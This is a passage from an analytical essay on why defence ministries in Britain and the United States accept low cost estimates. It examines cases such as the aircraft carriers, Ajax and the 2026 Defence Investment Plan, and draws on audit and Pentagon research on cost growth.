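A supplier may well expect to recover some of its losses. Gray found that changed requirements let firms reopen their prices. The Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be unable to hold a contractor to its share of the risk if doing so would cause the firm serious financial harm or stop the delivery of essential equipment. A yard that is the only possible builder of a warship is in a strong position to ask for help. Smith adds that a firm that wins development work with a low bid can gain the designs and know-how to become the only realistic choice for production, when it can make its money back.

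A firm may also bid at a loss to survive. In his Institute of Economic Affairs book, Hartley argues that large defence projects are now so rare that a contractor may have to choose between winning one and leaving the industry. The National Audit Office's *Adequacy of Budget for Demonstration & Manufacture Phase* (2013), a diagram of influences on project budgets, includes industry's "must win" attitude, its need for corporate survival and its willingness to accept an unrealistic contract, as well as the ministry's own optimism. The diagram shows what auditors thought mattered, but not how often any of it happened.

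Suppliers don't always get their money back. In 1997 GEC-Marconi, which BAE later took over, signed fixed-price contracts for the Astute submarines. According to Smith, BAE had to write down its profits by £750 million when the contract was renegotiated in 2003, and said it would never accept a fixed price again. The forecast cost of the first three boats still rose from £2.2 billion to £3.5 billion. It is hard to believe that anybody planned a loss that large. The industry had lost some of its submarine-building skills in the long gap since the previous class, and the bidders may simply have misjudged the work. They may also have gambled on recovering the money and lost, and the size of the loss doesn't show which happened.

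### Why nobody wants to find out

So far we have assumed that the navy and the yard know the true cost. Often they don't, but they could pay for a test. A technology demonstrator is a trial version of the riskiest parts of a system, built to find out whether they work before the main commitment is made. Smith (2012), in *Military Economics*, noted that every analysis of procurement failure since the early 1960s had recommended spending about 15 per cent of a big project's development budget on demonstrators. He wrote that this is "almost never done", because neither the military nor industry has an interest in revealing a project's difficulties before approval.

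Extending the first example shows why. Suppose the navy thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its ship will cost £300 million and a 70 per cent chance that it will cost £450 million. Without a test, it can submit £300 million and have a 90 per cent chance of approval. This is worth 90 points if the figure is right and 84.6 if it is wrong, or about 86 on average. With a test whose results the approver will see, the navy has a 30 per cent chance of a £300 million result, worth 90 points, and a 70 per cent chance of a £450 million result, worth 30. The average falls to 48.

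The test lowers the navy's chance of approval by 38 percentage points, even before counting the price of the test. Good news leaves the chance at 90 per cent, the same as without the test, and bad news can only lower it. This is true however likely the navy thinks the lower cost is. So even an honest navy that does not know what its ship will cost has a reason not to find out.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a demonstrator might help engineers fix a problem cheaply. A sponsor who valued that enough would pay for one. Smith observes that sponsors rarely do, which suggests that they usually care more about approval, though a shortage of early funding could also explain this.

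In his 2022 book, Smith extends the argument to everyone involved. The politician wants to announce an exciting project, particularly one that brings jobs. The military want the weapon, the civil servants need to spend their budget, and the firms want the contract. The politician may also be the approver, or the approver's boss. If he gains from the announcement, the Treasury may be the only part of government with a strong reason to question the cost. Smith reports that the defence ministry has always regarded the Treasury as its chief enemy.

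Optimism also helps people avoid arguments. In Smith's example, one group wants an armoured vehicle light enough to transport by air and another wants it well protected. Arguing openly might endanger the project, so they agree that technology will somehow provide both. Something similar happened when Britain left a joint armoured vehicle project in 2003. It wanted a highly protected vehicle that weighed under 20 tons and would fit in a Hercules transport aircraft. Germany insisted that this was impossible and, in Smith's account, was right. In 2019 Britain ordered more than 520 Boxers, the vehicle that the joint project had produced.

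No one has to lie for this to happen. Smith calls the conspiracy of optimism an example of "motivated beliefs", meaning that people come to believe what suits them. An officer whose promotion depends on this project being different from the last ten will look for reasons to believe it is, and his colleagues will agree because they need it to be true as well.

A 2026 Chatham House comment on research by its author and two scholars from King's College London is more critical, describing dishonesty as "endemic" in British defence planning. The behaviour it describes ranges from self-deception through budgetary "alchemy" to lying for self-interest. Officials in the examples would get the same payoffs from any of these, so the payoffs can't show which one an official was engaged in.

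### What would make the truth pay

If an approver corrects for low estimates by adding the same percentage to each one, the programme as a whole becomes more realistic, but each service has a stronger reason to quote low. Suppose the approver adds 40 per cent to every figure, in line with the average overrun that Gray found. The navy's low quote of £300 million becomes £420 million, which is closer to the truth. But an honest quote of £450 million becomes £630 million, which makes an honest service look far too expensive.

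The approver would do better to find out which figures are wrong. If he refuses any ship without a demonstrator or independent estimate, the navy can no longer keep its 90 per cent chance by avoiding a test, so it prefers 48 points with a test to nothing without one. This works only if the tester has no stake in the answer. Hartley, writing about outsourcing military services, warned that clients' wishes and the need to be paid influence consultants' evaluations. An estimator the sponsor can decline to rehire is in much the same position.

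The approver could also cancel more projects, but this is hard to do once money has been spent. Suppose a ship is worth £400 million to the country and the navy has won approval for it at £300 million. After spending £200 million, the ministry learns that finishing the ship will take another £250 million. It would have been right to refuse the ship at £450 million, but it is now right to finish it, because the remaining £250 million buys something worth £400 million. A sponsor who foresees this has no reason to fear a threat of cancellation. Contracts can weaken the threat further. Smith reports that the government elected in 2010 considered scrapping two aircraft carriers and found that cancelling them would cost more than building them.

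A government may therefore have to cancel some projects that are worth finishing, so that future sponsors believe it is willing to cancel theirs. American law is meant to compel cancellation after a 25 per cent overrun, but as Smith explains, the Defense Secretary can avoid this by reporting that the programme is essential, and usually does.

France may have come closer. In his 2012 lecture, Smith wrote that the French had avoided the optimism bias to some extent. They regularly cancelled projects that went over budget, and their procurement agency employed experienced engineers who did not depend on any one service for promotion. In the examples, regular cancellation raises *q*, and independent engineers make a low figure less likely to get through. But France had both, along with a closer relationship between the state and its arms firms, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them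 matters. France also had serious trouble with its nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*. Lord Currie's 2011 review of British defence pricing recognised the advantages of the French agency's technical experience but rejected a move towards the French system, because he thought the two countries' defence cultures were too different.

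## What did officials know when they approved troubled programmes?

British officials have incentives to approve a low estimate they doubt, but that doesn't show that anyone did. Showing it requires evidence that the buyer's side had a better estimate or a specific warning when it approved a particular programme. General reasons for doubt can only suggest complicity.

The aircraft carriers, the Nimrod MRA4 patrol aircraft, the Ajax armoured vehicle and the Defence Investment Plan of 2026 all had serious problems with cost, delay or performance. The investment plan has the fullest record, because ministers, officials and outside reviewers all gave evidence to MPs in the month after its publication.

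### The aircraft carriers

In 1998 a government defence review proposed replacing three small aircraft carriers with two large ones. It did not fully cost the new ships, although partial estimates already pointed to more spending than the ministry could afford. George Robertson, the Defence Secretary who led the review, described it in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) as an internal exercise that had to reach consensus and rested on trade-offs within the ministry.

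People seeking consensus find it awkward to question the price of a colleague's project. Gray later found that the service chiefs avoided vetoing one another's plans, and the same restraint may have protected the carriers in 1998. When an MP asked Robertson in 2025 which parts of his review had never happened, he said he thought all of it had been implemented, and mentioned the carriers. If he is right, the missing costs did not stop the project from going ahead.

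The government approved the main investment in 2007, at about £3.9 billion, and signed the contracts in July 2008. That December it announced that it would slow the work and that the ships would enter service one to two years late. By 2013 the expected cost was about £6.2 billion, 59 per cent more than the 2007 figure. The navy still got its ships, and the shipyards got years of work.

Part of that £2.3 billion increase came from the slowdown, so a more careful check of the 2007 estimate could not have found all of it. But the ministry changed the schedule only five months after signing. It probably knew, or could easily have found out, that its budget would not support the contract, which is a different failing from pricing the ships too low.

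The evidence suggests complicity in 1998, because somebody had produced the partial estimates and the review went ahead without completing them. Papers proving that the people who settled the review had seen those estimates would confirm this. The evidence for 2007 doesn't establish complicity, because it covers the budget as a whole and doesn't show whether anyone thought £3.9 billion was too low for the ships.

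### Nimrod MRA4

In 1996 the ministry ordered 21 Nimrod MRA4s from British Aerospace under a fixed-price contract. The firm was to rebuild existing Nimrods with new wings, engines and electronics, and the RAF expected them in service in 2003. The approved cost was about £2.8 billion. When the government cancelled the aircraft in 2010, the forecast had risen to about £3.6 billion and the order had fallen to nine.

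The total cost had grown by less than a third, but the cost per aircraft had tripled, from about £133 million to £400 million. The tripling overstates the error in the first estimate, because designing and testing nine aircraft costs about as much as designing and testing 21. The RAF was still going to pay more for fewer than half the aircraft, and it ultimately received none.

British Aerospace won an order against foreign competition, and the RAF gained a place in the programme for an aircraft it wanted. Rebuilding old aircraft also sounded cheaper and less risky than developing new ones. The ministry had some reason for caution because it had abandoned an airborne radar version of the Nimrod in 1986 after years of work. However, that project failed mainly because of its radar, so it was a poor guide to the cost of new wings.

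The fixed price also gave officials an excuse not to examine the bid closely, since the firm would bear any loss. The firm did lose money, but the ministry still had to renegotiate the contract in 2003 and then went without the aircraft.

The evidence does not show that officials were complicit. There would also have been a low price, a late aircraft and a renegotiated contract if they had sincerely believed the bidder. Showing complicity would take something like a ministry assessment from 1996 that priced the work well above the winning bid.

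### Ajax

General Dynamics builds Ajax, a family of six armoured vehicles, for the army under a contract worth about £5.5 billion. The army's main difficulty has been the effect of noise and vibration on crews, which stopped trials in 2020 and again in 2021 and remains a problem. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Drift at the MoD*, published in June 2026, 33 soldiers had reported symptoms after operating the vehicles. Five were still under medical review in March 2026.

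That March, the ministry said Ajax was safe when soldiers operated and maintained it correctly, within its design limits. It expected crews to do maintenance checks every time they stopped. The Public Accounts Committee thought this unreasonable, because soldiers in combat may need their vehicles for long periods. A true statement that a vehicle is safe under certain conditions can still mislead an approver if the army is unlikely to meet those conditions in a war.

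Rupert Pearce, the official in charge of defence procurement, was more open about the problem in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that July. He said that General Dynamics described Ajax as among the most tested vehicles of its kind, with 40,000 miles of trials, and that investigators had found it technically safe. But soldiers had suffered anything from severe motion sickness to short-term noise and vibration injuries. He had also discovered, to his "chagrin", that the ministry had no proper way to collect the crews' comments about Ajax, which had "dropped into the ether".

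Pearce's admission may count against complicity, because if the comments reached nobody, senior officials may not have known how bad the vehicle was. But trials had already stopped twice over the same complaints, so the ministry had good reason to ask the crews what they thought. If it didn't ask, it left a favourable claim untested. That could have been simple disorganisation, and Pearce's remark doesn't show that anyone preferred not to know.

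The army and General Dynamics both gained from optimism about the vehicle. Pearce spoke of a very large export market for the company and its factory in Merthyr Tydfil, once the army could support Ajax "in an unqualified way". The ministry is therefore judging a vehicle it also hopes to help sell, and an unfavourable army report would hurt those sales.

Pearce's own forecast was optimistic. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee asked whether the army would have six fully operable versions in the field within 12 to 18 months, meaning between July 2027 and January 2028, and Pearce said yes. The planned changes included automatic track tensioning, better air conditioning and improved training, but trials of rubber tracks, which he said could be another big improvement, had not yet begun.

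The later cost is uncertain too, and the ministry budgeted for it before it knew what it would owe. The Defence Investment Plan sets aside £1.1 billion for Ajax, which Pearce said covered the changes and a long-term support contract. The ministry and General Dynamics had agreed in principle how to share the bill but had not signed the terms. Pearce praised the company for spending heavily from its own funds and conceded that the ministry would also pay something, but he could not yet say how much.

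The evidence suggests that officials were complicit in the later assurances that the vehicle was nearly ready. They had specific warnings about noise and vibration and still lacked a way to hear from the people most affected. The evidence does not show complicity in the original purchase, because it concerns what officials learned long afterwards.

### Leaving out what the budget would not cover

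The ministry's plans for all its equipment are a better place to look for known omissions than any one vehicle programme. In December 2023 the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2023 to 2033* reported that planned equipment would cost £305.5 billion over ten years, £16.9 billion more than the budget of £288.6 billion. In the ministry's plan from the previous year, costs were £2.6 billion below the budget.

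Part of the change came from the navy. It had previously included only the costs it could afford, leaving out some equipment that the ministry expected it to provide. In 2023 it switched to including the full predicted costs, and its surplus of £0.7 billion became a deficit of £15.3 billion. Rising costs that year also contributed to the £16 billion swing. But an approver could have learned very little from the earlier surplus, because it left out the cost of equipment the navy was expected to provide.

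This is the closest these cases come to proof of buyer complicity. The navy, as sponsor, gave a total it knew to be incomplete, and the gap came from its own rule about what to count, not from a mistake about technology or inflation. The navy may not have been hiding anything, since it is reasonable to list only affordable equipment as long as every reader knows that is what the list contains. Approvers are misled only if they take the total for the full cost of what the government has asked for.

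Other parts of the ministry still left out costs they could not afford. The National Audit Office pointed out that the 2023 deficit was therefore understated, and that the ministry did not know the full figure. The ministry had also cut £35.9 billion from the forecast to account for expected savings and for projects it thought would not be delivered as planned. Some of that is sensible, since a late project spends less in the early years, but without the adjustment the deficit would have been £52.8 billion.

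The ministry did not plan to cancel anything in the short term. It told the auditors that cancellations would limit ministers' choices at the next spending review, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets. It then published no equipment plan for two and a half years.

### A gap that grew twentyfold

In June 2025 the government published the Strategic Defence Review, which made 62 recommendations. Robertson led the review, working with two other outside reviewers, the retired general Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy scholar Fiona Hill. The ministry was supposed to turn the recommendations into costed programmes in a Defence Investment Plan that autumn. The plan did not appear until 30 June 2026, about two weeks after the Defence Secretary, John Healey, resigned over its funding.

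The press release for the National Audit Office's November 2026 report, *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain*, gives four figures for the gap between the ministry's costs and its budget.

| Date | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | £1.4 billion | Forecast in the month of the Strategic Defence Review |
| November 2025 | £28.8 billion | Baseline for existing programmes and commitments |
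| February 2026 | £18.3 billion | Draft plan, after some decisions on savings |
| June 2026 | £1.2 billion | Published plan, after more savings and extra money |

The November baseline came to £314.9 billion over the four years to 2029–30, so the budget must have been £286.1 billion. If the June forecast used the same budget, it put costs at about £287.5 billion. In that case, costs rose by less than 10 per cent between June and November, while the gap grew twentyfold. The gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can multiply it.

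An error of 10 per cent is small beside the 40 per cent average that Gray found for individual projects, which makes an innocent explanation easier to believe. But £28.8 billion was still far more than the ministry could cover by moving money around, and the government did not agree how to deal with it until the following June.

### Thin data or convenience?

There is good evidence that the June estimates were weak. In the summer of 2025 the ministry reviewed its costs programme by programme and found them much higher than the estimates behind the Strategic Defence Review. According to the National Audit Office, the new estimates were also more detailed. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, gave another reason why the old estimates were weak. He said that when his party took office in 2024, the ministry and the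 Treasury did not have a common set of numbers, and that they agreed on one only during work on the review and the investment plan.

The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, took much the same view. In LBC's *Military will struggle to meet defence investment goals, spending watchdog warns*, he called the gap "a serious failure to accurately estimate costs". This is a charge of incompetence, not a claim that anyone knew the June figure was too low.

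Thin data explains why the estimate was wrong better than why it was too low. Suppose the ministry had 100 programmes of equal size, and its estimate for each was typically 30 per cent too high or too low. If the errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the total would typically be out by only about 3 per cent. An error of nearly 10 per cent would be very unlikely. So something probably pushed many of the estimates the same way, or the ministry had left costs out.

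Barrons offered a possible innocent explanation in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said it was clear by August 2025 that there was an enormous gap, "let's say" £24 billion over four years, after the ministry had looked at the figures again, added some new things and brought others forward. It brought them forward because of fears that Russia might attack NATO by 2030. On this account, part of the increase came from doing more work and doing some of it sooner.

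It is hard to say how much of the £28.8 billion this explains. Barrons was describing the gap between the money available and what his review's 62 recommendations needed, while the auditors were describing the cost of existing programmes and commitments, which may or may not include promises made after June. If most of the increase came from programmes that already existed in June, new tasks can't account for it.

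The case for convenience starts with the government's instructions to the reviewers. In the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review* (2026), a written answer to an MP, Pollard confirmed that the terms required the review to be affordable within the money available to defence. Barrons recalled being told that the review was not an exercise in getting more money. Aneen Blackmore, the ministry's finance director, told the Treasury Committee that the review's scenarios stayed within what the ministry had agreed with the Treasury. Within these limits, the reviewers could recommend cuts but could not conclude that defence needed a larger budget straight away.

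Such terms can be reasonable, because every government department has a budget and a review that ignored it would be of little use. Barrons's account also suggests that the reviewers did not simply produce the answer everyone wanted. He said their early work showed that the money then on offer would mean "enormous cuts", and that the plan became broadly workable only after the government improved the offer in early 2025.

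A second, more troubling condition was that the reviewers did not have to attend to the holes in the ministry's existing programme. At the Defence Committee hearing in June 2025, an MP recalled Barrons saying this, and Barrons agreed that it had held throughout. He added that the review had still balanced filling the worst holes over time against new technology. But the £28.8 billion gap appeared in the cost of existing programmes and commitments, the part of the budget the reviewers had the least duty to examine.

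The ministry had reason to worry about that part. Eighteen months earlier, the auditors had told it that its equipment plan was £16.9 billion over budget and that the true figure was higher. That deficit can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures, because it covered ten years of equipment spending, whereas they covered four years of all defence spending, and the government had promised more money in between. Even so, an official who knew about the earlier deficit should have been surprised by a gap of only £1.4 billion.

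The ministry's behaviour in June 2025 fits that doubt. City AM's *Absence of defence spending plan ‘entirely unsatisfactory’* reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee complained that month that the ministry would not tell them whether its spending plans were affordable. They accused its most senior official, David Williams, of making excuses. If the ministry had trusted a forecast that nearly balanced, it could have published it in response. But it had a good reason to wait, because it had only just received the review and planned to cost it properly by the autumn.

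Barrons said the gap was "not a surprise", because everyone knew there would be no new money for two years and little more for the rest of the Parliament. If senior people in the ministry saw it the same way, they let the government launch a plan whose early years they expected to be short of money. But he said this a year later, when he was defending his review against MPs who blamed it for the shortfall. The reviewers' published claim was only that the plan was affordable over ten years, which is compatible with a large gap in the first four.

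Witnesses disagree about how much money the reviewers had to work with. Barrons said they began with a budget rising to 2.9 per cent of national income by 2029–30. A senior Treasury official told the Treasury Committee that he did not recognise that number and that the published figure at the time was 2.6 per cent. Robertson recalled in 2025 that they had started from 2.5 per cent. The MPs estimated that 0.9 per cent of national income is worth £30 billion to £40 billion a year, so the 0.3-point gap between Barrons's figure and the published one is worth at least £10 billion a year. Barrons said the government had replaced the 2.9 per cent figure by the time the reviewers finished, so the discrepancy may not have affected the June forecast.

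A small gap in June let the government accept all 62 recommendations at once, the services keep their existing programmes, and the Treasury avoid discussing more money. By November the review was official policy, and a large gap had become the ministry's best argument for a bigger budget. The ministry might therefore have been tempted to exaggerate the second figure, much as Gray found that it asked for too much when budgeting for maintenance, but it worked out the November baseline with the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and the Treasury had no reason to let it inflate the figure.

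The June figure probably reflected both thin data and convenience, but the evidence for thin data is much stronger. The evidence for complicity is only suggestive. The ministry had general warnings that its existing programme cost too much, and it let the government launch the review before it had checked. But it did check within months, and its own staff found the gap. An organisation determined to protect a low figure would not have ordered a bottom-up review.

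### A figure that ministers did not recognise

By July 2026 it was clear that the government had a higher figure. Yet when the Treasury Committee asked about a gap of £28 billion, Pollard said he did not recognise "those precise figures". Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending, did not recognise the number either and said it was "never a formal ask". In November the National Audit Office reported that the ministry had established the £28.8 billion figure with the Treasury a year earlier.

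Both ministers may have been telling the truth as they knew it. Rigby had been in her post only since May. Pollard had worked on which equipment to buy and left the money to Healey. The ministry may also never have formally asked for £28.8 billion, since a baseline is not the same as a request. But the MPs did not get a figure for the gap, even though the chair asked for it repeatedly and a finance director from each department was sitting beside the ministers.

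This case concerns what Parliament was told after the Prime Minister and Chancellor had already decided to approve the plan. It shows how a department can keep an awkward number out of public view without anyone stating a false one. It also shows the effect of splitting the work. Pollard, the minister responsible for buying the equipment, told the MPs that he learned from a Treasury statement that some of the plan's money was still to be found in a later Budget.

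### The £1.2 billion that remained

Between November and June, the government closed all but £1.2 billion of the gap. The Treasury added £11.6 billion in cash and £3.4 billion in other measures. That left about £12.6 billion to find elsewhere, mainly by cutting or postponing spending on things such as equipment, housing and training.

The ministry made new commitments before reaching a settlement. On 2 March 2026, just after drawing up a draft plan that was £18.3 billion over budget, it announced a contract with Leonardo for 23 medium-lift helicopters. It expected to spend £680 million on them over the four years. The National Audit Office listed this among the decisions that had to be made early and that narrowed the choices left for the rest of the plan.

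The ministry's knowledge is much clearer for the final figure than for the first. The plan depends on £10.7 billion of efficiency savings by 2029–30, but the ministry had mature delivery plans for only £2.4 billion. If the £1.2 billion gap already allows for all the savings, missing one seventh of the other £8.3 billion would double it. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that the target was about 5 per cent of spending, in line with other departments, and that named people were accountable for each programme of savings. That may help, but MPs at the hearing pointed to the ministry's poor record of finding the savings it promises.

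The ministry also accepted that its cost forecasts were incomplete and that some costs were likely to rise. It already expected capital spending to exceed both the budget and the contingency in the first two years. Funding for training and other military activity would rise only with general inflation, although fuel and maintenance costs were rising faster. By November, conflict in the Middle East had added £1 billion to costs in 2026–27 alone, according to LBC, but the ministry could hardly have forecast that cost.

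The later years depend on money that no government has yet provided. The ministry has a budget of £297.7 billion for the first four years and assumed £611.9 billion for the following six, which raises the average annual budget by 37 per cent. Jeremy Pocklington, Williams's successor as the ministry's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee that the government had not decided in which year defence spending would reach 3 per cent of national income. The ministry accepts that the plan is likely to be unaffordable without the increases.

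The £1.2 billion figure fits the definition of buyer complicity better than the £1.4 billion one. In June 2025 the ministry had a weak estimate and general reasons to distrust it. A year later it had specific reasons to expect higher costs, some of them in its own forecasts, and it still called the plan broadly affordable. It did not hide most of these weaknesses, and the plan separates mature savings from the rest. The ministry and the Treasury were complicit in the final figure in the limited sense that they accepted a number they had good reason to think was too low. There is no sign that either deceived the other.

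## Do officials outside British defence also welcome low estimates?

Gray's account of British defence can be tested by checking whether estimates improve when people have less to gain from a low one. American defence allows this test because the Pentagon's budget has alternated between lean years, when programmes compete for scarce money, and good years, when it can fund more of them. If sponsors quote low to win funding, estimates made in lean years should be the least accurate.

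Pentagon officials also welcomed low estimates. McNicol (2022), who had overseen the Pentagon's reviews of cost estimates, studied 156 completed weapons programmes that the Pentagon had approved between 1965 and 2009. He wrote the paper, *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advises the Pentagon. He measured how much the cost per unit grew between the main approval and completion, after adjusting for inflation and changes in the number bought.

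| Period of approval | Lean years | Good years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

On these averages, a radar priced at $10 million would have cost $13.7 million in the lean years after 1986 and $10.2 million in the good years after 2002. According to McNicol, estimators worked the same way in lean and good years, and their figures went through the same review. If the overruns came from honest optimism about engineering, there is no obvious reason they would shrink when the defence budget rose.

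The 2 per cent figure is probably too low. McNicol counted only programmes that had finished by 2016, so those approved from 2003 onwards had at most about 14 years to finish. The median programme in his data took 13 years, which means many slower programmes from that period are missing, and slow programmes tend to have larger overruns. This problem affects the earlier period much less, and the gap of 28 percentage points in that period is still large.

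A bigger weakness is that the data cover only two lean spells and two good ones. McNicol dated the changes by events, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of September 2001, which left him less room to choose dates that suited his theory. But anything else that set those years apart could have affected the costs. In the late 1960s, for example, when cost growth averaged 74 per cent, the Pentagon required types of contract that nearly always went with high cost growth.

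### Separating the budget from other causes

McNicol tried to deal with this by estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. His equation is:

Cost growth (%) = 78.3 − 22.7*W* − 16.2*P* − *R* + 3.7*G* + 0.6*L*

*W* is 1 if the Pentagon approved the programme in a good year and 0 if in a lean one. *P* is 1 for a high-priority programme and 0 otherwise. *R* is the reduction associated with the purchasing rules of the time, compared with those of the late 1960s. *G* and *L* are the numbers of good and lean years the programme went through after approval.

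Under the rules of 1970 to 1982, *R* was 58.5, so a low-priority programme approved in a lean year started with 19.8 per cent cost growth built in (78.3 − 58.5). For a high-priority programme, the figure was 3.6 per cent. If the Pentagon approved the low-priority programme in a good year, the figure was slightly below zero, meaning the first estimate was about right.

The result for priority agrees with the invented example of the navy's ship, in which weaker projects had more to gain from a low quote. Some people had instead expected a service to underprice its most popular programmes to free money for the others. McNicol classed 33 programmes, including the F-22 fighter, as high priority because they supplied equipment central to a service's main combat missions. He had no record of how the services themselves had ranked them.

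The statistical support is weaker than McNicol suggests when he calls it excellent. The effects of budget and priority each have a p-value of 0.07, so if either factor made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The whole equation accounts for only a quarter of the variation between programmes.

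It also shows that low first estimates cannot explain the whole gap between lean and good years. Each good year after approval added 3.7 points to a programme's cost growth, while a lean year added almost nothing. A service that bought a basic aircraft in hard times may improve it when money returns, and those improvements raise its cost. A Pentagon database suggests that about 55 per cent of lean-year cost growth came from unrealistic first plans, while McNicol's own equation suggests just under a third. Even the lower share matters, but it would make low estimates one cause among several.

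The Pentagon was cautious about an earlier version of this research. Its *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) accepted that tight budgets and cost growth were very strongly correlated, but said the causes needed more study. McNicol found that only two of the 31 outside experts who contributed to a 2014 Senate collection on defence reform had mentioned competition for funding as an important factor.

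### How a manager lowers the figure

A tight budget gives the programme manager a motive, but McNicol argues that two further conditions must hold before the motive leads to cost growth. The manager must be able to shape the plan before Milestone B, its main approval and the rough equivalent of Britain's Main Gate. The approver must then accept the plan.

In his account, the manager works out, or hears from superiors, that the programme can't win funding at its realistic cost. By then it is easier to change the assumptions behind the cost than what the weapon is supposed to do. Estimators use an aircraft's weight to predict its cost, so the manager can assume a lighter aircraft. Faster production lowers the cost of each aircraft, so he can assume that the factory will build 40 a year when future budgets are likely to pay for 20. He can also count the same savings twice, or assume that engineers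 will reuse more of an old system's software than they can.

None of this changes the weapon, so the costs left out of the estimate reappear as work proceeds. Each assumption is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who thinks the aircraft will be heavier than assumed may struggle to prove it. McNicol drew this list from his years in the Pentagon, so it is expert testimony about what managers can do. His statistics cannot show how often they did it.

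### Why the approver accepts it

The approver has plenty of help in spotting such assumptions. A typical Milestone B review lasted more than six months and involved hundreds of people, including specialists in testing, engineering and cost. Yet costs later grew by more than half in 36 of the 110 programmes that the Pentagon approved when budgets were tight. McNicol concluded that senior officials had accepted plans "in the face of creditable evidence" that they were unrealistic, which amounts to buyer complicity. An earlier study had found full records for 25 reviews, and the approver ordered changes to the programme or its cost estimate in at most three of them.

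One reason is that the review set no limit on total spending. Officials examined programmes one at a time through the year, and approving one in March did not reduce the money available for another in June. That limit was set separately, when each service drew up its budget. An approver who let a low figure through therefore didn't have to say which other programme would lose money to cover the overrun.

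McNicol also thinks that approvers may have had a respectable reason for accepting low figures. When budgets are tight, a defence secretary can start fewer programmes, start less ambitious ones, or start many advanced ones and build them slowly. The slow option keeps more design teams and factories in work. But slow production costs more per aircraft, and a manager who admitted this in the plan would hurt the programme's chances of approval. If everyone accepts a low estimate, the Pentagon gets the slow option anyway, because it has to cut yearly production once the real cost becomes clear.

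He argues that an approver could reasonably have regarded this as the best choice available. Perhaps it was, though he had earlier estimated the cost of such growth at 2 to 8 per cent of all spending on major programmes. An approver with good intentions is still complicit, and Congress can't make the real choice unless the approver states it.

Paul Francis, an official at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, told Federal News Network that people don't want to be known for killing a programme. He thought it unrealistic to expect many of them to put aside all the incentives to approve one. These were his personal views, and he also blamed Congress for funding programmes that broke its own rules.

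The risk of cancellation was higher in America than in Britain. Nearly 20 per cent of programmes that passed Milestone B between 1965 and 2009 ended before production, some for reasons other than cost. But that is far below the rate at which an honest estimate became the navy's better choice in the invented example, so it might be too low to persuade a sponsor to give one.

Since 2018, the military departments that want the weapons have made most Milestone B approval decisions, which Congress moved from the Defense Secretary's office. If McNicol is right about the incentives, this change should have made low estimates easier to approve, but his data end in 2009, so they can't be used to test this.

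### What American auditors have found

GAO has described similar incentives for decades. Its 1984 review, *DOD Needs To Provide More Credible Weapon Systems Cost Estimates*, found that managers' efforts to keep estimates as low as possible sometimes made the estimates optimistic, but warned that its few cases could not represent the whole Pentagon. By 2008 GAO was also faulting those who approved programmes, attributing the Pentagon's funding problems largely to decision makers' "willingness to accept unrealistic cost estimates" and their commitment to more programmes than they could support.

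Sullivan (2014) gave the fullest explanation in *Defense Acquisitions*, his testimony to the Senate as a GAO director, starting with the timing of budgets. If the Pentagon planned to decide on a new programme in August 2016, it had to request the money in the budget sent to Congress in February 2015. The sponsor therefore had to name a cost 18 months before the decision, when the design and technology might still be uncertain. By the time better information arrived, the service had fought for the money and was unlikely to give it back.

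Sullivan also pointed out that a military service that wins approval for another programme may be able to justify a larger budget. A car company, by contrast, develops a new model with its own money and gets nothing back until it sells the cars, so it has a strong reason to find out the true cost first. If Sullivan is right, a low estimate may increase the total budget as well as the service's share of it.

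He thought programmes took risks without setting money aside for them because they could lose their funding if they showed any sign of weakness. This would explain the missing reserves that RAND Europe noticed in Britain, since a manager who includes a proper reserve makes the programme look expensive and risky.

Sullivan called optimism "a rational response to the way money flows to programs" and said bad actors were not the problem. He accepted that honest mistakes and unforeseen obstacles caused some overruns. But he believed the rest persisted because they let more programmes survive, and that everyone involved had been willing to accept them.

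Sullivan reported that the 80 major programmes of 2013 had a combined cost 42 per cent above their first full estimates and were on average 28 months late, although 50 of them had reduced their costs over the previous year. These figures measure the overruns but not their cause, which Sullivan inferred from many audits to be incentives.

Not all GAO publications support that inference. GAO's *The Importance of Cost Estimates in Establishing Budgets* attributes many low figures to poor estimating and says that contractors only occasionally bid unrealistically low to win. But an office can both estimate poorly and welcome low figures, since an office that likes the number it has been given has little reason to hire someone who might raise it.

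### Recent American programmes

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) attributed the Pentagon's continued acceptance of flawed plans to both structure and culture. It described officials who hurried to award large contracts and commit the money before another programme could take it.

The US Navy took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six Constellation frigates before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it announced that it was stopping work on four of them, and it has put the other two under review. The navy could not have had a reliable cost for a ship it hadn't finished designing, and it must have known that the design was incomplete. It is less clear whether anyone ignored a higher estimate, so the case is better evidence that the navy accepted an untested figure than that it accepted a false one.

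Sentinel, the air force's new nuclear missile, started development in 2020. By June 2025 its estimated cost had passed $129 billion, nearly $35 billion more than the first estimate. An error that large is equally consistent with an honest failure to understand the project and with deliberate understatement.

Schedules are better evidence of what officials know. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quotes GAO's annual review, which covered 104 programmes in 2026. Major programmes expect to take an average of 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, which the headline wrongly presents as the length of the delay. The average is likely to rise because several programmes have delayed important intermediate steps or have not yet set new delivery dates.

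Suppose a team planned to test a missile in 2027 and deliver it in 2030. If the test slips to 2029 and the team still promises delivery in 2030, the team has reason to doubt that date. It may have found a way to make up the time, but an approver who accepts the date without asking has not checked a doubtful estimate. The auditors said only that such dates raised questions about how realistic the estimates were.

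### Transport

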